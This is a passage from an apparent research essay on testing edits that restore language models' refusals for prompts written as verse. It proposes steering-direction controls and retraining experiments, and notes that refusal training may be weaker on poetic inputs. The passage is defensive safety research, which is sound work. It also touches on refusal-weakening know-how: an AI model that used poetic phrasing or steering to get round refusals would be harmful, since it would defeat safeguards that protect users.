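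An edit that restores refusals in verse should have to outperform the three controls used in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026): random directions of the same size, directions computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. In that paper, the real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behavior, while all three controls stayed near zero. The edit should also leave answers to harmless poems unchanged. Checking whether it resembles the refusal direction would not be enough, because Ong and colleagues found that this similarity did not reliably indicate how steering would affect refusals.

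The most serious limit is access to training data. Fine-tuning a finished model shows what can strengthen or weaken its refusals, but the original weakness may have had a different cause. The cleanest test would be to repeat refusal training from the model's state just before that stage, changing only the share of verse in the training data. Outsiders could do this only with a fully open model such as OLMo. The developers of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 could run it on their own models, with the external classifiers switched off, and publish the results without releasing the data.
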